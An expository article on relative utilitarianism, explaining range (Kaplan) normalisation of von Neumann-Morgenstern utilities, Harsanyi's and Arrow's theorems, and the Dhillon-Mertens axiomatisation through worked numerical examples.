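# Relative utilitarianism and Kaplan normalisation: comparing utility gains when utility ranges differ

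## Why can utilities not simply be added up?

Relative utilitarianism is a rule for ranking options for a group. It rescales each person's utility so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, adds the rescaled scores, and ranks the options by their totals. The rescaling is called range normalisation or, rarely, Kaplan normalisation. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine individual preferences into one ranking for the group.

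Relative utilitarianism builds on utilitarianism, which says that the better of two outcomes is the one with the larger sum of wellbeing. Jeremy Bentham made the doctrine widely known, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that even its best-known later defenders took the summing for granted. But adding up wellbeing requires numbers in a common unit. In an example from Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wants to know which friend would get the most out of it. This means comparing how much each friend would gain, regardless of how happy they are to begin with. Economists have a standard way of attaching numbers to one person's gains, but it doesn't provide a common unit for comparing them with another person's.

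### Numbers from lotteries

The standard numbers are von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern constructed in the 1940s from choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of options with a probability attached to each. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, a person likes bananas best, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. The banana is assigned a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If s is close to 1, the person takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0, the person takes the strawberry. At some value in between, the person is indifferent, and that value of s is the utility of a strawberry.

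An apple gets its score, a, in the same way. To score a 50–50 lottery between a strawberry and an apple, we can replace each fruit with the banana-or-coconut gamble that the person finds equally good. This gives a banana with probability 0.5s + 0.5a, and a coconut otherwise. So the utility of the lottery is its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

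The substitution works only if the person's preferences satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries. Their preferences are transitive, so if they prefer one lottery to a second and the second to a third, they also prefer the first to the third. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison never changes which side they prefer (the independence axiom). Finally, if one lottery is better than a second, which is better than a third, then some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture of them is worse.

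The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints is arbitrary. If we replace every utility u with au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, a lottery with expected utility E now has expected utility aE + b. The ranking of lotteries stays the same, and so does every choice. Such a replacement is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. Other transformations can change preferences between lotteries even if they keep the outcomes in order. If a strawberry scores 0.5, the person is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut. Squaring all the scores keeps the fruits in order, but the strawberry drops to 0.25 while the lottery stays at 0.5, so the scores no longer represent that indifference.

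Affine transformations preserve the ratios between differences. If the step from strawberry to banana is twice the step from coconut to strawberry on one of a person's scales, it is twice as large on all of them. For one person, this gives "a bigger gain" a meaning in terms of behaviour. In Harsanyi's test, someone gains more by moving from A to A′ than from B to B′ exactly when they prefer a 50–50 lottery over A′ and B to a 50–50 lottery over B′ and A. No such test compares two people's gains, because Ann's choices among lotteries fix only the proportions of her own gains, and likewise for Ben.

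### How the unit decides the winner

Ann and Ben have to choose between two options, x and y. Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y, and each has a vNM utility scale.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |
| Ben, multiplied by 10 | 10 | 20 |
| New total | 13 | 21 |

On the first set of numbers, x has the higher total, 4 to 3. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 gives y the higher total, 21 to 13, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The multiplication is an affine transformation with a = 10 and b = 0, so Ben would still make the same choices, among lotteries as well as among sure things.

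Ben's scores of 1 and 2 are as arbitrary as his 10 and 20, so the larger numbers are not an exaggeration. Multiplying his 1 and 2 by a positive number k gives totals of 3 + k for x and 1 + 2k for y, so x wins if k is below 2 and y wins if k is above 2. Ben's choices are the same for every k. The winner therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Adding a constant to his scores does not affect which option wins, because it raises both totals equally.

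### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result, later called Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, that seems at first to justify adding utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises. The first two are that each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and that society's ranking does too. The third is a Pareto condition, under which society prefers a lottery if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, and is indifferent if everyone is. It follows that a weighted sum of the individuals' vNM utilities represents the social ranking.

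The proof derives a sum from premises that seem far too weak to yield one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider two people who both like bananas best and coconuts least. On the social scale, let "a banana for each" score 1 and "a coconut for each" score 0. The problem is to find the social score, m, of the outcome in which the first person gets an apple and the second a strawberry.

Two lotteries each depend on a fair coin toss. In the first, the toss decides whether the two people get their apple and strawberry or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides which of them gets the good fruit while the other gets a coconut. Both lotteries give the first person an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and the second person an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both people are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, so society is too. The first lottery has a social score of half of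 m.

For the second lottery, let w be the social score of "banana for the first person, coconut for the second", and v the score of the reverse. The first person finds an apple as good as a lottery that gives a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. The second person has a coconut either way, so by the Pareto condition "apple for the first, coconut for the second" has a social score of aw. By the same reasoning, the strawberry outcome scores sv. Half of m therefore equals half of aw plus half of sv, so m = aw + sv. The social score is the sum of the two individual utilities, weighted by w and v.

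Each of the weights w and v is the social value of one person being at the top of their scale while the other is at the bottom. The Pareto condition makes both weights positive, and in this example they must add up to 1, but a society could set them at 0.5 each or at 0.99 and 0.01 and still satisfy every premise. In the case of Ann and Ben, Harsanyi's theorem allows a society to weight their original scores equally and choose x, or to give Ben's scores ten times the weight of Ann's and choose y.

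Harsanyi's theorem does not establish equal treatment, even though some statements of it end in an unweighted sum. Since the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, one can always multiply the weights into the scales beforehand and leave them out of the formula. Any inequality in the weights then remains in the choice of scales. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, concedes this one and takes him to have established weighted utilitarianism at most.

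Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do recover equal treatment by adding a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. The principle is hard to object to, but it presupposes that we can already tell when Ann and Ben are at the same level. Anyone who can tell this for every level already has most of the missing comparisons between people. Harsanyi held that people who accept his premises must act as if they compared utilities between persons, whether or not they have the facts to do it properly. This is true in the sense that the weights set a rate of exchange between Ann's gains and Ben's. But the rate comes from the social ranking, so it cannot help anyone who is still deciding what that ranking should be.

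### Is vNM utility a measure of wellbeing?

A second gap between Harsanyi's theorem and utilitarianism has been written about more than the first. Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, but the theorem adds up numbers that summarise choices among gambles. The economist Amartya Sen objected that these might be different quantities, and the economist John Weymark later developed the objection.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of wellbeing. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of wellbeing each. In another, the first has 10 and the second has none. The sums of wellbeing are equal, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The sums of utility are about 4.5 and 3.2, so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights favours the even split. This ranking is prioritarian, meaning that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. For Sen the theorem therefore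 "does not yield utilitarianism as such". Weymark added that the sum itself depends on a convention. The same preferences can also be represented by utilities that don't follow the expected-value rule, and the social ranking is not a linear sum of those utilities.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) develop one of the two main lines of reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless options by total wellbeing, and assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's premises. The riskless ranking then has two additive representations, one in wellbeing and one in vNM utility. Given enough variety in people's situations, both can represent the same ranking only if each person's wellbeing is an affine transformation of their vNM utility. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about lotteries,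 which a prioritarian has no reason to accept.

Greaves challenges the question itself. Saying that one cubic package is "twice as big" as another could mean that it has twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume. Ordinary usage determines which package is bigger, but not which of these "twice as big" means. She suggests that before decision theory, people similarly knew which lives were better for the person living them, but "wellbeing" had no settled meaning when it came to how much better. If so, Harsanyi made a vague word precise, and there was no independent quantity that his definition could have failed to match.

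Whether Harsanyi or Sen is right, vNM utilities lack the common unit needed to add them across people. If Harsanyi is right, they correctly represent the proportions between each person's gains in wellbeing, but Ann's scores of 3 and 1 could still be replaced with 30 and 10. Greaves sets aside the comparison between persons as a separate issue, and Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that their result does not establish equal weights. If Sen is right, the question of what to measure also remains open.

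### Arrow's theorem

One response is to give up on quantities and work from people's rankings alone. The economist Kenneth Arrow took this route while he was still a graduate student. He looked for a procedure that turns any preference profile, meaning a list of every person's preferences, into a social ranking. The modern version of his conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, has five parts:

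- The procedure works for every possible preference profile.
- Its result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society. (This is a weaker Pareto condition than Harsanyi's.)
- There is no dictator, that is, no single person whose strict preferences society follows whatever the others want.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences between those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

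With three or more options, no procedure satisfies all five. Majority voting on pairs, for instance, fails the second. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

IIA is the condition that matters most for relative utilitarianism. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, motivates it with an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their lists. He argues that the dead candidate's name should surely be struck out and the result should depend on the rest. Rank-order voting fails this test. In his example, two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y, with 4 points for a first place down to 1 for a last. Candidate x beats z by 10 points to 8. If y, whom all three voters place below x, is removed and the remaining places score 3, 2 and 1, x and z tie at 7, because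 y no longer adds a point to x's lead over z on each of the first two lists.

The example does not quite fit the condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a candidate's death changes the available options but not the preferences, whereas IIA compares different preference profiles over the same options. Arrow's other defence is more direct. Wine-lovers and abstainers share out bread and wine, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow feels that the wine-lovers have no claim to extra bread, since tastes for unavailable goods should not count. He rightly presents this as a value judgement.

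### Why IIA shuts out strength of preference

Arrow allowed only rankings into his procedure. Sen proved in 1970 that letting in vNM utilities, which contain information about the size of gains, does not remove Arrow's impossibility as long as nobody may compare units between persons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) quotes Sen's comment that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons" in a discussion of the result.

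When there are only two options, x and y, an affine transformation can turn any pair of unequal scores into any other pair in the same order, because it has two free numbers, a and b. Ann's 3 and 1 become 1000 and 0 if a is 500 and b is −500, and other values of a and b would turn them into 0.001 and 0. Lotteries between x and y add no information, because anyone who prefers x wants the highest possible chance of x. So Ann's utilities for the two options show only that she prefers x.

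To learn more, one has to bring in a third option. Suppose Ann scores z at 0. She is then indifferent between y for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of x and otherwise z. Suppose instead that she scores z at −17. Now she gives up y only if the chance of x is at least 90%. In the second case the step from y to x is small beside the step from z to y, and in the first it is the larger of the two. This is the only kind of evidence about strength of preference that vNM utility provides, and all of it runs through z. Ann prefers x to y in both cases, so IIA demands that society rank x and y the same way in both, provided Ben's preference between them also stays the same. (Whether her attitude to z is a good yardstick for her attitude to x and y is a fair question, and z might just be dreadful.)

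Baccelli explains that when the procedure has to handle every possible profile, IIA is equivalent to a weaker independence condition combined with a ban on using anything beyond each person's own ranking. The weaker condition requires the social ranking of x and y to depend only on people's utility numbers for x and y. Classical utilitarianism satisfies it if someone supplies those numbers in a common unit.

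Arrow recognised two ways of comparing people's utilities, direct measurement and comparison "with other alternative social states", and saw that his conditions ruled out both. Harsanyi favoured something like direct measurement. He supposed that psychological laws connect a person's circumstances and character to their utility. He argued that although our estimates of those laws are poor, a judgement can be meaningful even if it is often mistaken. Relative utilitarianism takes the second approach. It measures each person's gain as a fraction of the difference in utility between their worst and best options, and so violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

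## How does range normalisation work, and what is Kaplan normalisation?

Range normalisation needs two inputs: any vNM utility scale that represents a person's preferences, and a reference set, the options that supply the person's minimum and maximum. Subtract the minimum from each utility, then divide by the utility range, which is the maximum minus the minimum. For an option a:

normalised utility of a = (u(a) − min u) / (max u − min u)

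The formula is the same under the name "Kaplan normalisation", and relative utilitarianism ranks the options by the unweighted sum of the scores.

Suppose that Ann and Ben have three options, which also form the reference set.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Raw total | 102 | 70 | 0 |
| Ann, normalised | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben, normalised | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
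| Normalised total | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

Option x has the higher raw total because Ann's numbers happen to be larger. Her utility range is 100 and Ben's is 10, so after normalisation, moving from x to y lowers Ann's utility by 0.4 and raises Ben's by 0.8, which gives y the higher total.

Ann's score of 0 for z means only that nothing else in the reference set is worse for her, so she need not be badly off under z. An option from outside the set could score below 0 or above 1 on the same scale.

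The formula divides by zero for someone who is indifferent between all the options in the reference set. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives such a person a score of 0 for every option. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) leaves the person out of the sum. Both conventions produce the same ranking, as would any other constant score, because a constant changes every option's total by the same amount.

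When the reference set is infinite, utility may have no maximum because it can approach a ceiling without reaching it. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, therefore uses the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound in place of the minimum and maximum. This works whenever utility is bounded. If utility rises without limit as consumption increases, there is no finite range to divide by and the method does not apply.

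### Why the unit no longer matters

If we replace Ben's utility u with au + b, where a is positive, his best and worst options stay the same. His new minimum is a(min u) + b and his new maximum is a(max u) + b. The b's cancel, leaving a(u − min u) in the numerator of his score and a(max u − min u) in the denominator. The a's then cancel too, so his score doesn't change. Nobody else's score changes either, because each person's formula uses only that person's own utilities.

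If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, he scores the options at 20, 100 and 0. The raw totals become 120 for x and 160 for y, so the winner by raw total switches from x to y. Ben's normalised scores are still 0.2, 1 and 0. The normalised ranking therefore depends on people's preferences and the reference set, not on which of the equivalent scales is used to represent those preferences.

Harsanyi's theorem left society free to choose the weights on people's utilities, and relative utilitarianism specifies them. Dhillon writes the rule as a sum of utilities, each divided by its range, so Ann's weight is 1/100 and Ben's is 1/10. She doesn't subtract the minimum, which makes no difference to the ranking. The weights depend on the ranges, so if Ben's utilities grow tenfold, his weight shrinks to a tenth of what it was.

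Another way to get rid of arbitrary units is the mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which multiplies people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. If z is what happens when Ann and Ben fail to agree, x yields 100 × 2 = 200 and y yields 60 × 10 = 600. Multiplying Ben's scale by 10 turns these into 2,000 and 6,000, so y still has the larger product. Dhillon, following Sen, explains that a change of unit rescales the whole product in Nash's solution, while in relative utilitarianism the weights change to compensate.

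Dividing by other quantities can also remove the effect of each person's choice of unit. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes normalising as "a simple way to regain scale invariance", and this applies to more than one kind of normalisation. For example, we could subtract each person's minimum from all their scores and then divide by the sum of the results, so that each person's scores add up to 1. A change of unit then cancels out, as it does with the range.

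Dividing each person's scores by their sum can still pick a different winner from range normalisation. Suppose Ann scores x, y and z at 100, 10 and 0, and Ben scores them at 0, 10 and 8. Range normalisation gives totals of 1 for x, 1.1 for y and 0.8 for z, so y wins. Dividing by sums gives about 0.91 for x, 0.65 for y and 0.44 for z, so x wins. Ben loses influence under the second method because his total is split between the two options he likes. The invariance proof is a reason to normalise somehow, but dividing by the range in particular needs a further argument.

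With only two options, range normalisation removes differences in how strongly people prefer one to the other. In the example from the previous section, Ann scored x and y at 3 and 1, and Ben scored them at k and 2k for an arbitrary k. Ann's normalised scores are 1 and 0 and Ben's are 0 and 1, so the options tie whatever k is. Anyone with a preference gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so adding the scores amounts to majority voting. Dhillon accordingly suggests that her derivation of relative utilitarianism extends the mathematician Kenneth May's theorem about majority rule to larger sets of options.

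### Scores as probabilities

Ann's normalised score of 0.6 for y is the probability p at which she is indifferent between getting y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is 100p, which equals y's utility of 60 when p is 0.6. Likewise, Ben's score of 0.2 for x means that he is indifferent between x and a lottery with a 20% chance of y and an 80% chance of z.

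The previous section used the same kind of gamble, with the banana and the coconut as prizes, to fix the utility of a strawberry. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) observe that vNM theory has used such gambles from the beginning to produce a scale from 0 to 1, though between two arbitrary options. In range normalisation, the prizes must be each person's own best and worst options in the reference set, so Ann's gamble is between x and z, and Ben's is between y and z.

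The move from x to y is therefore as bad for Ann as if her chance of getting her best option rather than her worst fell from 100% to 60%. For Ben, it is as good as if his chance of getting his best option rather than his worst rose from 20% to 100%. Relative utilitarianism gives a percentage point of Ann's chance the same weight as a percentage point of Ben's.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, turn this into something one could observe in the choices of a social planner. They ask how much probability the planner would shift from one person's best option to that person's worst, in return for a small shift the other way for someone else. For a relative utilitarian the rate of exchange is always 1. (The question has a definite answer only if lotteries can vary one person's prospects while leaving everybody else indifferent.)

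Suppose a planner choosing for Ann and Ben is indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives an 80% chance of x, the second gives a 60% chance of y, and both give z otherwise. For Ann, the first lottery is as good as an 80% chance of her best option, and the second is as good as a 36% chance, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For Ben, they are as good as 16% and 60% chances of his best option. Moving from the first lottery to the second would therefore cost Ann 44 percentage points and gain Ben 44. A planner who is indifferent trades their chances one for one, as relative utilitarianism does, and both lotteries have a normalised total of 0.96. A planner who cared twice as much about Ben would prefer the second lottery.

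The scores require no evidence beyond people's choices among lotteries, which sets the method apart from its rivals. Fleurbaey and Zuber count four specific proposals for measuring utilities in a comparable way:

- count the smallest differences that a person can notice, and treat them as equal for everyone;
- use answers to survey questions about happiness or satisfaction;
- imagine an observer who doesn't know which person they will turn out to be, and ask what they would prefer;
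- set a good option at 1 and a bad option at 0 for each person, which is range normalisation if these are the best and the worst.

The first two depend on comparing people's perceptions, and the third on different observers arriving at the same preferences.

None of this proves that a point of Ann's chance is worth as much as a point of Ben's. Fleurbaey and Zuber call the move from the 0–1 scale to comparisons between people a "leap", and many critics have rejected it. The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of a rich person and a poor person who face small gambles over a dollar. If winning the dollar is the best outcome for each and not winning it is the worst, each gains 1 on the normalised scale by winning, although the dollar presumably does far more for the poor person.

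Defenders of the method have often replied that they never claimed otherwise. The mathematician John Isbell and the economist Uzi Segal, for instance, treated the equality of everyone's best options, and of everyone's worst, as a principle of fairness. This reply answers the charge of getting people's feelings wrong, but it gives up on a factual comparison of gains. If the method assigns Ben 0.8 and Ann −0.4 for a move from x to y, these numbers aren't evidence about who really benefits more.

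The probability interpretation also shows how attitudes to risk affect the scores. Someone who dislikes risk gives up a middling option only for a high chance of the best one, so middling options get high scores. Suppose two people share 100 units of consumption, and each cares only about their own share. One is risk-neutral, with utility equal to their consumption, c. The other dislikes risk and has utility √c. Their normalised utilities are c/100 and √c/10, so 25 units score 0.25 for the first person and 0.5 for the second.

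The sum of the scores is largest when the cautious person gets 25 units and the other gets 75. An extra unit raises the cautious person's score more than the other's below 25 units, and less above 25. Fleurbaey and Zuber find it odd that this threshold depends on the exact shape of people's utility curves, so that at the same level of consumption the more cautious person has priority in some pairs and not in others. They propose adjusting everyone's scale so that a small amount of extra consumption counts equally for everyone at the poverty line.

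### Normalising before or after taking expectations

So far the options have been certain. When they are lotteries, we can normalise the utilities of the prizes and then average, or average first and normalise the resulting expected utilities. The two procedures agree as long as the reference set includes each prize as a certain option, along with all the lotteries over the prizes. If they disagreed, relative utilitarianism would be ambiguous.

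To see this, let m be a person's lowest utility for any prize, M the highest, and r the range, M − m. Normalising first gives each prize a score of (u − m)/r, where u is the person's utility for that prize. The probability-weighted average of these scores is (expected utility − m)/r, because m and r are the same for every prize and the probabilities add up to 1.

If we average first, each lottery gets an expected utility, and we then need the smallest and largest of these. An average can't be below the smallest number in it or above the largest, so every expected utility lies between m and M. A lottery can put a probability of 1 on a single prize, so the worst prize for certain has an expected utility of m and the best prize for certain has an expected utility of M. The range over lotteries is therefore r again, and the normalised score is (expected utility − m)/r, as before.

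An even chance of x or y illustrates this. Ann's expected utility is 80, which normalises to 0.8, the average of her scores of 1 and 0.6. Ben's expected utility is 6, which normalises to 0.6, the average of his scores of 0.2 and 1. The lottery's total is 1.4, halfway between the totals for x and y. Since a lottery's social score is always the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores, society's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility, as Harsanyi required, and no lottery can score higher than its best prize.

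The proof relies on m and r staying fixed, so it fails if someone recomputes the range in each state of the world. Suppose Ann's house has a 10% chance of burning down. She can buy full insurance, which leaves her with a utility of 95 whatever happens. Without insurance, she saves the premium and has 100 if the house survives, but 0 if it burns.

| | Fire (10%) | No fire (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
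| Insured | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Uninsured | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Insured, one range for all outcomes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Uninsured, one range for all outcomes | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Insured, new range in each state | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Uninsured, new range in each state | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Ann prefers to insure, and a single range from 0 to 100 preserves this preference, but recomputing the range in each state reverses it. Insurance raises her utility by 95 if there is a fire and lowers it by 5 if there isn't, but after recomputing, both differences become 1. This changes the decision as much as if Ann thought no fire was 171 times as likely as a fire, instead of 9 times. If everyone in a town were in Ann's position, they would all prefer to insure, but the sum of their recomputed scores would still rank going uninsured first. This violates the Pareto condition without any disagreement between people.

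A milder problem arises if the reference set contains only the two actions open to Ann. She can't choose "house survives, no premium" for certain, so her expected utilities run only from 90 to 95. Normalising over these gives insurance a score of 1 and no insurance a score of 0, rather than 0.95 and 0.9. She still ranks insurance first, but the gap between her scores is now 20 times as wide, so her preference counts 20 times as much when it is weighed against other people's. Peitler and Schlag warn against a similar confusion when they discuss a related rule by the economist Yves Sprumont. His reference set consists of outcomes, so one can't just replace it with a menu of uncertain actions.

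Brandl avoids both problems by fixing the range over outcomes and then computing each action's expected utility from the normalised utilities. The two procedures agree given each person's own probabilities, but further difficulties arise when people disagree about those probabilities.

### Where the method and the name come from

Arrow discussed the method in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, he credited 0–1 utilities to Abraham Kaplan, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, apparently on the basis of a conversation. This credit presumably explains the label "Kaplan normalisation", though it is uncertain who first used it. Arrow had also thanked Kaplan in his 1950 article "for guidance in formulating the problem", but he didn't discuss the normalisation there. Because the label is rare, a writer's formula is a safer guide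 to what they mean by it.

Arrow reported the idea without recommending it. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) quotes him calling it "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding or removing an inferior option can change how the others rank.

Later writers have rarely agreed about whom to credit for the normalisation. Fleurbaey and Zuber trace its history along several separate lines. Luce and Raiffa described it in 1957 without naming a source. The economist Peter Hammond cited Isbell's 1959 work and a 1971 paper by Frederic Schick. Segal cited Xiren Cao, who arrived at the rule in the early 1980s while studying bargaining and called it the "modified Thomson solution".

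Others pointed to the bargaining theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, who in 1975 proposed a solution that equalises people's normalised gains instead of maximising their sum. If z is again what happens when Ann and Ben fail to agree, the solution gives them a lottery with a one-third chance of x and a two-thirds chance of y, which both score at about 0.73. The total is about 1.47, less than the 1.6 that y offers. Peitler and Schlag point out that no social preference satisfying the vNM axioms could produce Kalai and Smorodinsky's choices. In this example, society would have to rank the lottery above both x and y, although they are its only prizes.

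The name "relative utilitarianism" was in use by 1993, when Dhillon and Mertens wrote *Relative Utilitarianism*, a discussion paper from the Catholic University of Louvain. Their article of the same title appeared in *Econometrica* in 1999 (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999). Their main contribution was to prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over lotteries.

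## Which axioms relating different profiles single out relative utilitarianism?

Harsanyi's premises apply to one preference profile at a time. For Ann and Ben's current preferences, the premises yield a weighted sum of utilities. But if Ben changed his mind about a single option, society could switch to completely different weights without violating any premise. Börgers and Choo give two examples of what this permits. A society could almost ignore people who prefer a to b because it regards them as having bad taste, or it could give extra weight to people whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, to protect minorities.

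One way to rule out such policies is to adopt axioms that compare society's rankings under different profiles. To see what these axioms have to achieve, let v₁, v₂ and so on be people's utilities after range normalisation. (Using these scales assumes nothing yet, because Harsanyi's theorem holds whichever scales represent people's preferences.) Under a profile R, society ranks lotteries by the sum

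w₁(R)v₁ + w₂(R)v₂ + … + wₙ(R)vₙ

where the weights are positive and each may depend on the whole profile. Relative utilitarianism is the case in which all the weights are equal under every profile. To derive it, one has to show that Ann's weight, relative to other people's, doesn't depend on what the others want, on what she wants, or on the fact that she is Ann.

### Redundant options

Dhillon and Mertens replaced Arrow's IIA with a weaker condition, independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the other options. If people change their minds only about redundant options, and these options remain redundant, the social ranking of the other options must stay the same.

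Let φ(R) be the social ranking under profile R, and let A′ be a subset of the options. Suppose everyone has the same preferences over lotteries on A′ in R as in R′. Suppose also that in both profiles, every lottery over the options outside A′ has a counterpart over A′ that everyone finds equally good. Then φ(R) and φ(R′) must rank all lotteries over A′ the same way. Dhillon states the condition in roughly this form and calls it "weak IIA*".

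Suppose Ben likes only d and is indifferent between a, b and c. Ann likes a best, and she changes her mind about b.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, before | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann, after | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before the change, Ann finds b as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of c. Ben does too, since b and the lottery are both worth 0 to him. After the change, the same holds for a lottery with a 90% chance of a and a 10% chance of c. Option b is redundant both times, so society must rank lotteries over a, c and d as it did before.

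Range normalisation satisfies this requirement, because a and c keep their scores of 1 and 0. Dividing each person's scores by their sum also removes arbitrary units, but it violates the requirement. Ann's scores add up to 1.6 before the change and 1.9 after it, so her score for a falls from 0.625 to about 0.53, while Ben's score for d stays at 1. A lottery with a 60% chance of d and a 40% chance of c has a total score of 0.6 both before and after the change. Society would therefore switch from preferring a to preferring the lottery, although nobody has changed their mind about a, c or d. Dhillon gives a similar example, dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options. That rule also removes the units and treats everyone alike, but it fails the redundancy condition because a middling option affects the standard deviation.

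Arrow's IIA would rule out much more. Brandl considers two people and three options, f, g and h. One person scores them at 1, 0 and α, and the other at 0, 1 and α, where α is strictly between 0 and 1. Neither person's order of the options depends on α, so IIA requires the same social ranking whether h is nearly as good as the best option for both people or barely better than the worst. Under relative utilitarianism, h totals 2α and the other two total 1 each, so h comes last if α is below ½ and first if it is above. The redundancy condition allows this, because h is redundant only when α is exactly ½. Dhillon and Mertens say their weakening of IIA chiefly removes the requirement that intensities of preference make no difference.

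The condition also has a geometric form. If we plot each lottery as a point whose coordinates are Ann's and Ben's utilities, the lotteries fill a polygon, or at least a line. A redundant option can move around inside the polygon without changing its shape. Dhillon argues that if society respects unanimous indifference, the condition amounts to letting the weights depend only on this shape. Society may therefore consider how good the available lotteries are for each person, but not what they are lotteries over. This rules out a penalty for people who like a particular option, because applying it would require knowing which option it is.

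### The theorem of Dhillon and Mertens

Dhillon and Mertens assume that everyone has vNM preferences over lotteries on the same options, and that any combination of such preferences may occur. A social welfare function φ assigns to each profile a social preference that also satisfies the vNM axioms. They worked on the axioms for several years, and Dhillon and Mertens (1996), in *Relative utilitarianism an improved axiomatisation*, describe that version as largely superseding the one from 1993. Apart from independence of redundant alternatives, the main conditions are:

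- **Monotonicity.** Let R′ be the same profile as R, except that Ann is indifferent between all options in R′. If society ranks p at least as high as q under R′, and Ann prefers p to q under R, then society prefers p to q under R. (If Ann finds p and q equally good under R, society still ranks p at least as high.)
- **Anonymity.** If people exchange preferences, the social ranking stays the same. In symbols, φ(R) = φ(R′) whenever R′ lists the same preferences as R in a different order.
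- **Continuity.** Small changes in people's preferences don't make the social ranking jump, in a sense that needs careful definition.

Monotonicity implies the Pareto condition if we also assume that society is indifferent between all options whenever everybody is. The argument starts with everybody indifferent and lets people acquire their actual preferences one at a time. Suppose that nobody prefers q to p, and that Ann prefers p. If Ann comes last, society ranks p at least as high as q until her turn, and her preference then makes society prefer p. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of individual utilities therefore represents the social ranking under every profile.

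Monotonicity also limits how the weights can depend on other people. If Carl joins Ann and Ben, monotonicity is a kind of Pareto condition between Carl and the ranking that society would have if he were indifferent to everything. By the reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem, social utility must then be a weighted sum of Carl's utility and the utility for Ann and Ben together. Carl's preferences can therefore change the weights of Ann and Ben only by a common factor, so the ratio between their weights stays the same.

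Dhillon gives an example of a rule that violates this while satisfying anonymity and the redundancy condition. Under this rule, each person's weight is 1 divided by their score in the lottery that maximises the product of everyone's normalised utilities. Nash's bargaining solution would choose the same lottery if everyone scored 0 without an agreement. If Ann scores x, y and z at 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben scores them at 0.2, 1 and 0, the product is largest at y, so Ann's weight is about 1.67 times Ben's. If Carl then joins, with a score of 1 for x and 0 for y and z, the product is largest at a lottery with about a 71% chance of x and a 29% chance of y. Ann scores about 0.88 in that lottery and Ben about 0.43, so Ann's weight falls to about half of Ben's, although neither has changed their preferences.

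Once the weights no longer depend on other people's preferences, the range follows quickly. Let λ(u) be Ann's weight when we write her utility on some arbitrary scale u. Moving one of her middling options can't change λ(u), because we are free to give the other people preferences that make this option redundant. Her weight therefore depends only on her maximum and minimum. Adding a constant to u leaves her preferences as they were, so only the difference between the maximum and the minimum can matter. And multiplying u by 10 must divide the weight by 10, or society's ranking would depend on the unit. The only possibility left is

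λ(u) = k / (max u − min u)

for some positive number k, and anonymity makes k the same for everyone.

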